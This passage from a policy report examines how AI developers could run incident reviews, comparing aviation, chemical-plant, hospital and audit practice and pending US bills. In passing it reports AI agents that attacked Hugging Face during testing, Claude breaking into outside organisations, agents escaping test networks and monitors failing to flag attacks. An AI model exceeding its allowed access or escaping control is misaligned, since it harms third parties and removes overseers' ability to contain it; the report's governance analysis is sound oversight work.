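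The Board kept the system and continued to depend on the parties' experts. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service (2006) still listed two concerns that Congress might want to examine: the Board's heavy reliance on people with a stake in the result to gather facts and analyse data, and companies' lobbying over the wording of findings. Some experts wanted the Board to make more use of government laboratories and universities. The Board's later rules on witnesses' lawyers and companies' own reviews make improper influence harder, but they did not end its dependence on the parties.

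The TWA case shows the limits of a duty to disclose. An investigator who doesn't know a study exists can't ask for it by name, and the company may have little reason to volunteer it. Another party with its own experts might know about the study, or at least doubt the company's answer. That is the best argument for the defenders' view that competing interests help, but it depends on there being several well-informed parties.

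### Chemical plants and British workplaces

American chemical plants investigate their own incidents, so their rules are a closer parallel to an AI developer's incident review. The federal workplace safety regulator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Its process safety management standard requires employers to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical. They must begin as soon as possible and within 48 hours.

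The investigation team must include at least one person who knows the process involved. If a contractor's work played a part, the team must also include one of the contractor's employees. Other members must have the knowledge and experience to investigate thoroughly. The team's report must describe the incident, its contributing factors and any recommendations. The employer must promptly resolve the findings, record what it did, and review the report with everyone whose job is relevant to the findings, including contract workers.

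Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules are this specific about incident reviews. A similar rule would require both companies to include someone on the review team who understood the model or the test, and to show the findings to the evaluators who ran such tests. Anthropic involved its test contractor, Irregular, voluntarily.

The standard also requires an employer to give its incident investigators the information they need, even if it is a trade secret. The employer may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement to protect the secret from competitors.

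The standard does not require the team to be independent. It doesn't exclude people who made the decisions under investigation, and a plant manager could lead the team. It would help prevent a review that lacked technical knowledge, but not one that was too lenient toward management.

In Britain, the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977 allow a trade union recognised by the employer to appoint employees as safety representatives. After a notifiable accident or dangerous occurrence, these representatives have a right to inspect the relevant part of the workplace if it is safe to do so and the interests of the employees they represent might be involved. They may also inspect other areas as far as necessary to find the cause.

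In Britain, employers must give safety representatives reasonable help with inspections, including facilities for independent investigation and for private discussion with employees. Managers may be present in the workplace during an inspection, but they can't insist on joining the private discussions. Safety representatives have had this legal right for decades, and it is very similar to the private interviews that METR asked AI developers for in October 2026.

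Their powers are modest. They can raise what they find with the employer, but the employer decides what to do. Employers may also withhold documents prepared for legal proceedings, and information whose disclosure would substantially damage the business for reasons other than its effect on health and safety. An AI developer could try to withhold much of its training data under these exceptions. The rights also depend on union recognition, and the separate regulations for employees without a recognised union don't include the same right of inspection.

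### Boeing's delegated reviewers

Boeing's certification staff had more authority than either of these groups. The FAA has too few engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, who remain on the company's payroll, to approve parts of the design on its behalf.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led to several inquiries into this arrangement. In its 2020 final report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated staff who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it doesn't prove that Boeing punished anyone. But a reviewer who expects punishment may keep quiet even if the company would not have punished them.

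The committee also found cases in which delegated staff, who were formally acting for the FAA, knew of safety problems but did not tell the agency. In one case, staff knew that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. MCAS later played a central part in both crashes.

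In 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at such manufacturers to interfere with delegated staff. Boeing also changed its reporting lines. An expert panel appointed under the new law reported in 2024 that the changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs.

The FAA has practical reasons to delegate. It would need far more engineers to do the work itself, and manufacturers would still employ many of the people who know the designs best. But delegation let Boeing's staff grant approvals on the regulator's behalf while their managers controlled their careers. An AI developer would create the same problem if it treated its safety team's approval of an incident report as an independent check. The Board avoids most of this problem by taking facts from the companies' experts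 and making the judgment itself.

### Calls for an independent investigator

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for more than three years, most recently as its Safety Transparency Lead, and then published an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear. He also argues that the AI industry should rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, who are used to designing systems in which no single fault or human error causes a disaster.

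As Tom's Hardware reports it, Robinson's argument is about safety culture and does not include a role for company staff in investigations. His experts would still need AI researchers to explain the evidence. A nuclear engineer may be able to work out why several safeguards failed together, but not why a model treated a real server as part of a simulation. AI investigations could combine the two kinds of knowledge as the Board's groups do, with an experienced investigator leading and the company's specialists helping to establish the facts.

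*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes more detailed recommendations. Kara argues that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced useful lessons but were too narrow. Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

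GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix the failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The brief also recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting. These measures would address many of the gaps in the Hugging Face inquiry, but none of the seven recommendations gives company staff a defined role. A law based on them would still have to specify who interviews employees and whether their managers may attend.

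LawAI, a legal research institute, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, have also called for independent analysis after incidents. Earlier academic work on AI incidents had borrowed from older industries. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same "security-critical" category as civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-sciences research, and uses those sectors to justify a legally mandatory regime. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines how companies, users and victims might report harm, but explicitly excludes whistleblowing. This leaves out some of the people most likely to notice incidents on a developer's own servers.

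### Bills in Congress

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, has proposed the closest equivalent to the NTSB, a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The board would have five members, could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them.

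The subpoena power matters most for company staff, because the board could question an engineer without asking her employer to put her on a list. The bill would also let individuals report near misses through an anonymised system. But the board's investigations would focus on federal civilian systems and other systems that support critical infrastructure, so an attack on a private company such as Hugging Face would not clearly qualify.

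Two House members, one from each party, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would set up an investigations board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill has rules on members' conflicts of interest and access to information, and the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would have to hold a majority vote to open an investigation and publish its criteria for choosing cases. Neither account mentions a role for staff of the company under investigation.

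The FRONTIER Act would produce more incident reports but would not create a comparable investigator. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill by an advocate at the Canary Institute, explains that developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A model's escape from its developer's control would count even if it harmed nobody. Employees could use the bill's confidential reporting mechanism, which accepts submissions from the public, but the version introduced in July had no whistleblower protection. The bill would not let the government demand documents or testimony about an incident.

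The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says these assessors would examine a company's practices and its response to the risks it detects. The assessment might include how the company handles incidents. However, an assessor that the company hires and can replace is in a weaker position than a public investigator.

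The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a means of shutting down their systems. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that it would also require them to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI's agents began the attack during a test, and most of them ran on an unreleased model.

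A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and require developers of advanced AI to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill would also create a system of federal charters and a new government department. A much narrower law could give regulators the same access to staff for investigations alone.

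| Proposal | Who would investigate | Power to obtain evidence | What it would do with company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI brief | Independent investigators, in sufficiently serious cases | Developers must preserve specified data | No defined role |
| Markey's bill | A five-member federal board | Subpoenas | Could require their testimony; would accept near-miss reports from individuals |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | Rules on access to information | No role in the published summaries |
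| FRONTIER Act | No dedicated investigator | Mandatory reports, but no subpoenas | May use a confidential channel; no job protection in the July version |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security would receive reports | Developers must preserve forensic records | No role in the published summaries |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new department would regulate developers | Full access to systems and facilities | Regulators would have full access to them |

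Letters that members of Congress have sent to Anthropic and OpenAI can expose gaps in a company's account, but they don't give anyone the right to interview its engineers.

None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. The Democrats won majorities in both houses that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear how Congress will approach AI. Establishing a review board by law could matter as much as designing it well. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 on the model of the NTSB, but without its own statute or subpoena power. A departmental memo dissolved the board in January 2025 while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon breach of American telecommunications companies.

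### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

The shortage of qualified outsiders is a reason to copy the party system, which the Board adopted to deal with a similar shortage. But someone at the investigating body must know enough to challenge the company's experts. RAND's warning about poor training at the Board would apply even more strongly to a new AI board. If nobody on its staff understood how developers train large models, the company's researchers could effectively determine its findings, even without a vote. The BRIDGE AI Act, another of the November bills, could help CISA recruit, because it would bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov.

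The idea that the parties' interests balance one another applies less well to AI. In aviation, an airline may dispute the manufacturer's account, and a pilots' union may dispute both. After the Hugging Face attack, an AI board could have named OpenAI, Hugging Face, the ExploitGym benchmark's developers and the maker of Artifactory as parties. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in. But only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model and why it had restarted the tests, so none of the others could have corrected it on either point. OpenAI's safety researchers had no independent organisation like a pilots' union to speak for them in the inquiry.

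A rival developer would have the expertise to challenge OpenAI, but it would also have commercial reasons to embarrass the company or learn its methods. The Board's rules would normally exclude a competitor whose products and staff had nothing to do with the accident. Independent researchers could provide some of the same expertise if the investigator hired them directly.

A bigger difference is that the AI company controls the evidence. An airline must preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records until the Board takes custody or releases them. Federal regulations also let the Board enter property, take records, and decide when and how to test the evidence. METR had no such powers at OpenAI and had to work with what the company supplied.

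Unlike investigators of an aircraft crash, AI investigators can give several teams exact copies of the transcripts and, in principle, rerun the model many times. A right to visit the developer's offices would not be enough for this, because an AI board would need access to enough computing power and a legal duty on developers to preserve the right model version and the software around it.

Trade secrets are a problem in aviation too. A company marks the confidential pages that it gives the Board, which can share them with other parties during the investigation. The Board may publish confidential commercial information when it is needed to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the statement of probable cause. It must first give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment or object. The Board makes the final decision, whereas in the Hugging Face inquiry the company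 did.

An AI board would probably have to be more cautious than the Board about what it shared. A short description of a training method might save a rival developer months of work, whereas a competitor can't build an airliner from a few pages of an accident report. This risk is a good reason to limit circulation among the parties and to delay publishing some details, but a weaker reason to withhold evidence from the investigator. American chemical plants already have to give trade secrets to their incident investigators.

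Aviation investigators also know when a major crash has happened, whereas some of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months. Even a board with strong powers could not have investigated them until someone recognised what the model had done. Employees at AI developers therefore have a role before an investigation starts, and an investigator would need a way to hear from them directly. Aviation has confidential schemes for reporting near misses, separate from its crash investigations, but most of the AI proposals give much less detail about how an incident would first be reported than about what should happen afterwards.

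## Do people speak more openly when a review is confidential or free of blame?

Employees who are willing to talk can often tell a reviewer things that aren't in any log. Research on hospitals and aviation suggests that people report more when they don't expect punishment or exposure, although most of it can't separate that effect from other changes made at the same time. Research on cybersecurity shows that confidentiality can also stop an organisation from learning, especially when lawyers decide what stays confidential. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

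### Why better hospital units recorded more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, expected hospital teams that worked well together to make fewer drug errors. She found the opposite, as she told a 2019 meeting of the AAMC, which represents American medical schools. Across eight hospital units, detected error rates were higher where staff gave their nurse manager and unit better ratings, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper. CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior* reports that the best units seemed to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

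Edmondson suspected that the better units were simply more willing to admit their mistakes. She had a second researcher observe and interview the staff, without telling him or her the results or hypotheses. In the two units that reported the most errors, nurses said that documenting mistakes was normal and that they weren't afraid to tell the manager. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in a more punitive unit who said that after an error she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Edmondson called the climate in the more open units "psychological safety".

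Keeping the second researcher uninformed made that person less likely to see only what Edmondson hoped to see. But eight units is a small sample, and Edmondson could not count errors that nobody detected. She therefore couldn't measure how much of the gap came from openness rather than real differences in care.

The study gives a reason not to judge AI developers by their incident counts. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it found more transcripts to search, not because Claude had done something new. A developer that reports no incidents may have safe models, poor monitoring or staff who are afraid to report, and a regulator that punished high counts would encourage the last two. A high count doesn't prove that a company is open either, since the count would also rise if its models behaved worse. A fairer comparison would hold detection constant, for instance by running the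 same monitor over the same kind of transcripts each month.

Edmondson also found that openness varied between wards of the same hospital. She attributes this openness to the small work group, typically four to 20 people, rather than to the culture of the whole organisation. A chief executive's promise to welcome bad news may therefore make little difference to an engineer whose team leader resents hearing it.

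### Denmark's air traffic controllers

In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to reveal the contents of safety reports under the country's freedom of information law. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by the authority's director of quality and analysis (Christensen, 2007). The Danish parliament responded with a new reporting law, which came into force in August 2001.

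The law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety problems. It forbids the authority from disclosing the reports and prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. According to GAIN Working Group E's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation specialists, the protection applies only if the person reports within 72 hours, and it does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

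Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of Denmark's confidential, non-punitive reporting system, compared with 15 the year before. That comparison exaggerates the change, because most of the new reports were about less serious events. Reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

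Confidentiality may not explain all of these large increases. The same law made it an offence not to report. Naviair also introduced electronic forms, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, and began telling controllers what had come of their reports. Any of these could have increased reporting even without a promise of immunity.

The fall in 1998 is better evidence about confidentiality, since it followed exposure rather than a package of reforms. A case in the Netherlands supports the same conclusion. In 1998 a Delta airliner had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. A court later found three controllers partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers' reports of incidents then fell by half, according to the aviation journalist Julian Moxon. Prosecution seems to have discouraged them from reporting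 even without punishment.

More reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Analysts in Denmark noticed that aircraft were straying onto runways, and found that the problem mainly involved leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. Christensen shows that after a safety campaign, such incidents in private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to nine in 2006. This was probably because the runways became safer, not because pilots stopped reporting, since the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports a year on average.

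### What NASA's reporting system protects

The United States created its first aviation reporting system after an airliner hit high ground near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which received about 30,000 reports a year in the early 2000s. NASA neither employs nor regulates the pilots who write to it. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, consider this independence critical to the system's success.

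The immunity offered under FAA policy is limited. A pilot who reports to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, but the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The policy excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases that reveal a lack of competence. It also excludes pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The policy binds only the FAA, so an airline could still discipline its own pilot.

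That last gap would matter a great deal at an AI developer, where a safety researcher is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. A similar scheme for AI would need a rule against retaliation by the company as well as a promise of leniency from the government.

NASA's system also has limited capacity to analyse what it receives. Dekker and Laursen write that it often just passes pilots' stories on to others who might face the same situation. Its remit largely excludes making sure that an airline or manufacturer fixes the problem.

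### When a quick confession ends the inquiry

Dekker and Laursen also studied an unnamed organisation for two years as it changed who received its incident reports. It had 1,400 employees, including 400 front-line operators. At first, operators reported to their line managers, who usually gave them a reminder or some retraining. About six months into the study, operators began reporting instead to confidential safety staff, who were fellow operators.

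Operators then sent in more reports, with more useful detail. Under the old system, fear had not only kept them quiet but had often led them to admit an error quickly, because a confession satisfied the manager and ended the questions. One operator said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and added that the line manager had encouraged this. Operators said they reported more after the change mainly because they felt they could make a difference, and only secondarily because they no longer feared punishment.

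The study had no comparison group and reported no figures for the increase. The researchers also worked closely with the new safety staff, which may have made them more inclined to see success. Even so, the quick confessions are a useful warning to AI developers. A company that promptly admits to a misconfigured test may seem candid, and may even believe its own account, while nobody asks about the model's behaviour.

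The results also support letting safety researchers conduct interviews. Operators said a colleague who understood the job asked better questions than a manager did. The operators could also comment on the report before publication. An AI safety researcher could bring the same understanding of the job to an interview with a colleague, provided the researcher's own work isn't part of the problem.

### Blameless, just or immune

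In a blameless review, reviewers ask what made a mistake possible without considering who deserves punishment. Under a "just culture" disciplinary policy, an employer excuses honest errors but may punish recklessness. Full immunity protects everyone who reports, whatever they did.

Suppose three engineers at an AI developer each leave a test connected to the internet. One mistypes a setting. Another skips a required check because everyone on her team does. The third knows that the connection is live but carries on to meet a deadline. In a blameless review, the reviewers would ask why the company's systems failed to catch the problem in each case. In a just culture, the employer would excuse the typing error and probably discipline the engineer who knowingly took the risk, while full immunity would protect all three.

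The skipped check is harder to judge. The psychologist James Reason recommends a substitution test, described by GAIN Working Group E, in which reviewers consider whether an equally competent and well-motivated colleague would have done the same in those circumstances. If so, punishing the engineer would achieve little, and the company should find out why her team stopped making the check.

Reason objects to "no-blame" cultures because they fail to deal with people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, take dangerous risks. The guide adds that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with employees. Careful staff would see the company protect a colleague who had endangered them. A just culture can avoid this problem without threatening most people. Reason says that in aviation organisations that have tried to separate culpable actions from blameless ones, only about 10% of the actions that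 contributed to bad events seem culpable.

But staff also need to know what can still get them disciplined, and to trust their managers not to change the rule. Alaska Airlines promised that it would generally not discipline people who took part in an error investigation. It made an exception for a "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care, but it defined a series as more than one error and left managers to judge each case. An employee with one past mistake might well have decided to keep quiet about the next.

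New Zealand's aviation authority chose recklessness as the threshold for punishment, but the country's Civil Aviation Act still made carelessness an offence, and the authority believed that this discouraged reports. OpenAI's leaders say they forgive good-faith mistakes, but that promise will do little to encourage candour until the company tells staff in advance which mistakes it covers, including mistakes in dealing with outside investigators.

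A blameless review can also protect executives from scrutiny. If a report says that "time pressure" led a team to restart a test too early, readers need to know who set the deadline and whether anyone objected. Reviewers can record both without recommending that anyone be fired.

### How lawyers shape what gets written down

Confidentiality works differently when it comes from legal privilege, which does not protect the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that a server was exposed, the company may be able to withhold the conversation but not that fact.

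After a cyberattack, American companies often hire investigators through a law firm so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired after the Hugging Face attack, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines the effects of this practice, based on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022.

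None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because the report would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, nearly all helped shape its wording, and one told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs.

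Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator recommended nine improvements and the company made only three, a future opponent could argue that one of the other six would have prevented the next attack. Many lawyers said spoken advice was enough. Investigators replied that complicated advice is hard to convey aloud, that the staff who heard it may leave, and that lawyers often garbled it when they passed it on. Without a written recommendation, technical staff also found it harder to persuade managers to pay for the repairs.

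Lawyers also often limited the main discussions to a few senior decision-makers. The employees who knew the systems best would join a call, answer questions and then have to leave, so they couldn't correct a mistaken theory that came up later. Some investigators said that asking for information through lawyers took so long that evidence could disappear.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't show how common these practices are across all companies. They found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists and rankings of specialist firms, and did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds commercial data and a workshop, but it also relies on 69 interviews from the same project, so it does not independently confirm the findings. Neither paper tests whether employees speak more frankly to a lawyer in private, which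 is the usual argument for privilege. Both mainly show what happens to the information afterwards.

### The rulings behind the practice

Many of the lawyers blamed the courts, which decide whether a report is privileged by asking whether the company commissioned it for legal reasons or would have needed it anyway. In 2017 a court protected a report on a breach at Experian, a credit bureau, partly because the investigators had delivered it to the company's outside lawyers. Courts have since looked more closely at the work itself, according to *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise.

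The most influential ruling concerned the bank Capital One, which had hired the security firm Mandiant in 2015, well before its breach. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for nearly identical services. The bank shared Mandiant's report with its board and dozens of technical employees. In 2020 a court refused to treat the report as protected. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before this ruling, and at least 75% did not afterwards.

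In 2021 another court refused to protect a report for Rutter's, whose own technical staff had worked alongside the investigators. In a 2024 case involving Samsung, the court also counted wide circulation of the findings against the company. These rulings make it easier for victims of a breach to learn what went wrong. But they also penalise a company for doing things that make a review better: using investigators who know its systems, involving its engineers and sharing the lessons.

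A company can try to avoid this by running separate legal and technical investigations. The retailer Target did so after a breach, and in 2015 a court protected its legal investigation. But the investigations have to actually be separate. In a case against the law firm Clark Hill, the court refused to protect the first team's report after finding no evidence that the supposed second team had worked on the incident. Most lawyers in the interview study said companies rarely run two investigations for this purpose.

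### What this means for an AI developer in court

OpenAI has already fought over material of this kind. Authors suing the company for copyright infringement wanted to know why it had deleted datasets of pirated books. They had obtained limited access to employees' Slack messages, according to LegalReader. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over its in-house lawyers' messages too.

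A more senior judge overturned the order in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026). OpenAI had said it deleted the data "due to non-use", and the judge held that this statement revealed no legal advice and so did not waive privilege, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. An employee's frank message to a colleague may therefore end up in court, but the same message sent to a lawyer to get legal advice probably won't.

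California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents makes this question relevant to safety staff. Suppose a researcher wants to write in an incident review that her team warned in May about unauthorised message boards. That sentence could help her colleagues find out why nobody acted on the warning, but it could also help the state prove that the company knew about the problem. A cautious lawyer would prefer that she say it on a privileged call rather than put it in writing.

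Anthropic would also find it harder to persuade a court that an incident report was mainly for its lawyers if it circulated the report as widely as its Risk Reports, which go to at least 200 employees. Giving a privileged document to an embedded assessor could waive the privilege, which may help explain why METR cannot see privileged material at Anthropic.

Even so, fear of lawsuits doesn't always prevent disclosure. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published damaging accounts of their own incidents. But the Hugging Face attack was already public, and before Anthropic published, it had notified the organisations that Claude broke into. The temptation to write nothing down is probably greatest when an incident has no outside victim and nobody else is likely to discover it.

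Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would cover a company's response to a cyber incident whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share its analysis with insurers, regulators and its own technical staff without losing the privilege. In return, it would have to disclose specified evidence about the breach. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, safety staff could write candidly while transcripts and logs went to the authorities. The rule could still hide wrongdoing if the review contained the only record that an executive had ignored a warning, so the privilege should not cover documents written before the incident.

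### Who silences whom

Even when promised confidentiality, people may not speak openly if the wrong person is listening. The operator who misled a line manager did so with the manager's encouragement. A manager at an AI developer could discourage honest answers just by attending the interview, particularly answers about who approved a test.

Lawyers can discourage investigators, as well as witnesses, from speaking openly. Law firms choose which investigators to hire, and one investigator told Schwarcz and colleagues that investigators are generally "a lot more afraid of the lawyers than the client". An outside AI assessor who depends on a developer to invite them back has a similar reason to be tactful, even when no lawyer is involved.

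There is less evidence about colleagues whose own work is under review. Some lawyers in the interview study preferred to hire a new security firm after a breach because the existing one might play down its own failures. A researcher who built a monitor might do the same if they sat in while a junior colleague explained why it had missed an attack. Interviewing them separately would take little effort.

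Outsiders who intend to publish can make people more or less open. The number of Danish reports halved after their contents became public, and Korbak's secondhand account of frightened former colleagues at OpenAI suggests that something similar may be happening there. But OpenAI researchers told METR's team about the earlier message boards, and the published report did not name the researchers. Denmark now publishes statistics and analysis from its reports without identifying anyone. That is harder for an AI developer because, if only four people worked on a test, their colleagues could probably guess who had spoken even if the report left out every name.

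## When should safety staff be part of a review, and when should they be kept out?

A developer can give safety staff some roles in a review and keep them out of others. The six roles carry very different amounts of power, so someone who shouldn't judge a failure may still be able to explain or repair it.

### What safety staff add, and what they put at risk

Safety staff can usually interpret the evidence faster than anyone else, because they already know which oddities in a transcript also appear in harmless tasks.

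Safety staff also know about earlier near misses. OpenAI's researchers, for example, told METR's team about the unauthorised message boards. That knowledge helps them notice when a review leaves out a question. If an alarm failed to sound, reviewers might establish that the monitor was running and stop there, whereas an engineer who remembers an argument about the monitor's sensitivity would ask who chose the setting. Safety staff will probably also have to carry out the fixes, so they can say early whether a proposed fix would work.

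One reason to keep safety staff out of a review is that they may be judging their own work. Financial interests and personal loyalties can also bias them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. A researcher with shares could lose money if a harsh finding delays a release. They might also be reluctant to write that a friend's carelessness caused the incident, or that the manager who decides on promotions approved an unsafe test.

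Safety staff can also be biased toward overstating danger. Someone who has campaigned for slower AI development may be too quick to see a dangerous motive behind a model's mistake, and a team that wants a bigger budget benefits from an alarming report. Companies worry about leaks too, but that is a reason to control who holds sensitive files, not to doubt someone's technical judgment.

Reviewers need expertise most when they gather and interpret evidence, and impartiality most when they decide who or what was at fault. Most objections to including safety staff are therefore about giving them the final judgment.

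### How accountants and auditors define the problem

Accountants face a similar problem whenever they check figures for a company that pays them. Their international code of ethics, from the standard-setting body IESBA, names five threats to sound judgment. The definitions carry over easily to a review at an AI developer:

1. A self-interest threat arises when money or another interest could sway someone's judgment. A researcher's bonus might depend on releasing the model on time.
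2. A self-review threat concerns earlier work on which someone now relies. An evaluator who certified a test network as sealed might have to explain how an agent got out.
3. An advocacy threat arises when someone promotes an employer's position so strongly that they lose objectivity. A researcher might have spent months defending the company's monitoring in public.
4. A familiarity threat arises when a long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic. A reviewer might have worked beside the test's designers for years.
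5. An intimidation threat arises when real or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. One of the code's own examples is the threat of dismissal over a disagreement about how to report financial information.

The code defines self-review more broadly than most people would, including earlier work "by another individual within the accountant's firm or employing organization". An employee who never worked on a failed monitor could therefore face a self-review threat when relying on a colleague's tests of it. Under the code, an accountant can still do the work if a reasonable and informed third party would consider the threat acceptable. Otherwise, the accountant must remove the cause, apply safeguards that reduce the threat enough, or decline the work.

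IESBA also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. A safety researcher may judge her own team fairly, but people outside the company cannot tell whether she did. Independence in appearance matters more for a published report meant to reassure customers or regulators than for an internal repair.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor gives assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The auditor may still advise on that activity if they disclose the connection before accepting the job.

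The distinction between assurance and advice is useful for incident reviews. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a comparison of the current standards with the previous edition, quotes a definition of advisory services that includes forensic work. By analogy, the person who wrote a monitor could disclose that connection and then help reconstruct what the monitor did during an incident, but could not certify that its design was reasonable.

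The 12-month period suits AI less well. A researcher who wrote a monitor 18 months ago may still feel protective of it, especially if the company still uses it. A developer would do better to ask whether someone's work is part of what failed, regardless of when they did it.

The standards also warn against basing an auditor's performance rating mainly on the views of the managers under audit. AI developers could easily adopt this rule. If a safety researcher is reviewing an incident that began in a training team, the head of that team should have no say in the researcher's pay.

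When auditors can't avoid a conflict of interest, the standards suggest reassigning the auditor, rescheduling the work, adjusting its scope, or hiring outsiders to perform or supervise it. Rescheduling is a poor choice after an AI incident because logs may disappear. Adjusting the scope can be worse, since a company could remove the conflict by dropping the question that embarrasses it.

### What researchers propose for AI companies

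In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argued for auditors who work inside the company, because employees could examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, while outside auditors could see only its outputs. Most of them worked at Google, so they knew what insiders could see. Outside auditors can now see more, as METR's access at Anthropic shows, but still less than employees can.

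Their method has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees leads the audit, while engineers supply documents and answer questions. During mapping, the auditors list who worked on the system and who is helping with the audit. They also interview people close to the project, because decisions that each made sense on their own can together cause a failure. In an incident review, the list would show from the start which helpers had a conflict of interest, and the interviews could reveal how, for example, a network engineer's shortcut and an evaluator's assumption together let an agent escape.

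If documents are missing, auditors may ask the product team to write them retrospectively, or the auditors may write them. This step works less well in an incident review, because a document written after the incident may describe what people wish they had considered. Reviewers would need to label it clearly and rely more on messages from the time.

Raji and colleagues designed the method to check products before launch, and they illustrate it with two hypothetical ones, a tool for screening for child abuse and a photo booth that responds to smiles. Their paper therefore can't show how well the method works when staff fear blame for a real incident. It does cite surveys of tax compliance that suggest companies are more willing to respect an audit that follows a fixed and vetted method. If the same holds for AI, a developer should write its rules on who takes part in a review before an incident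 occurs.

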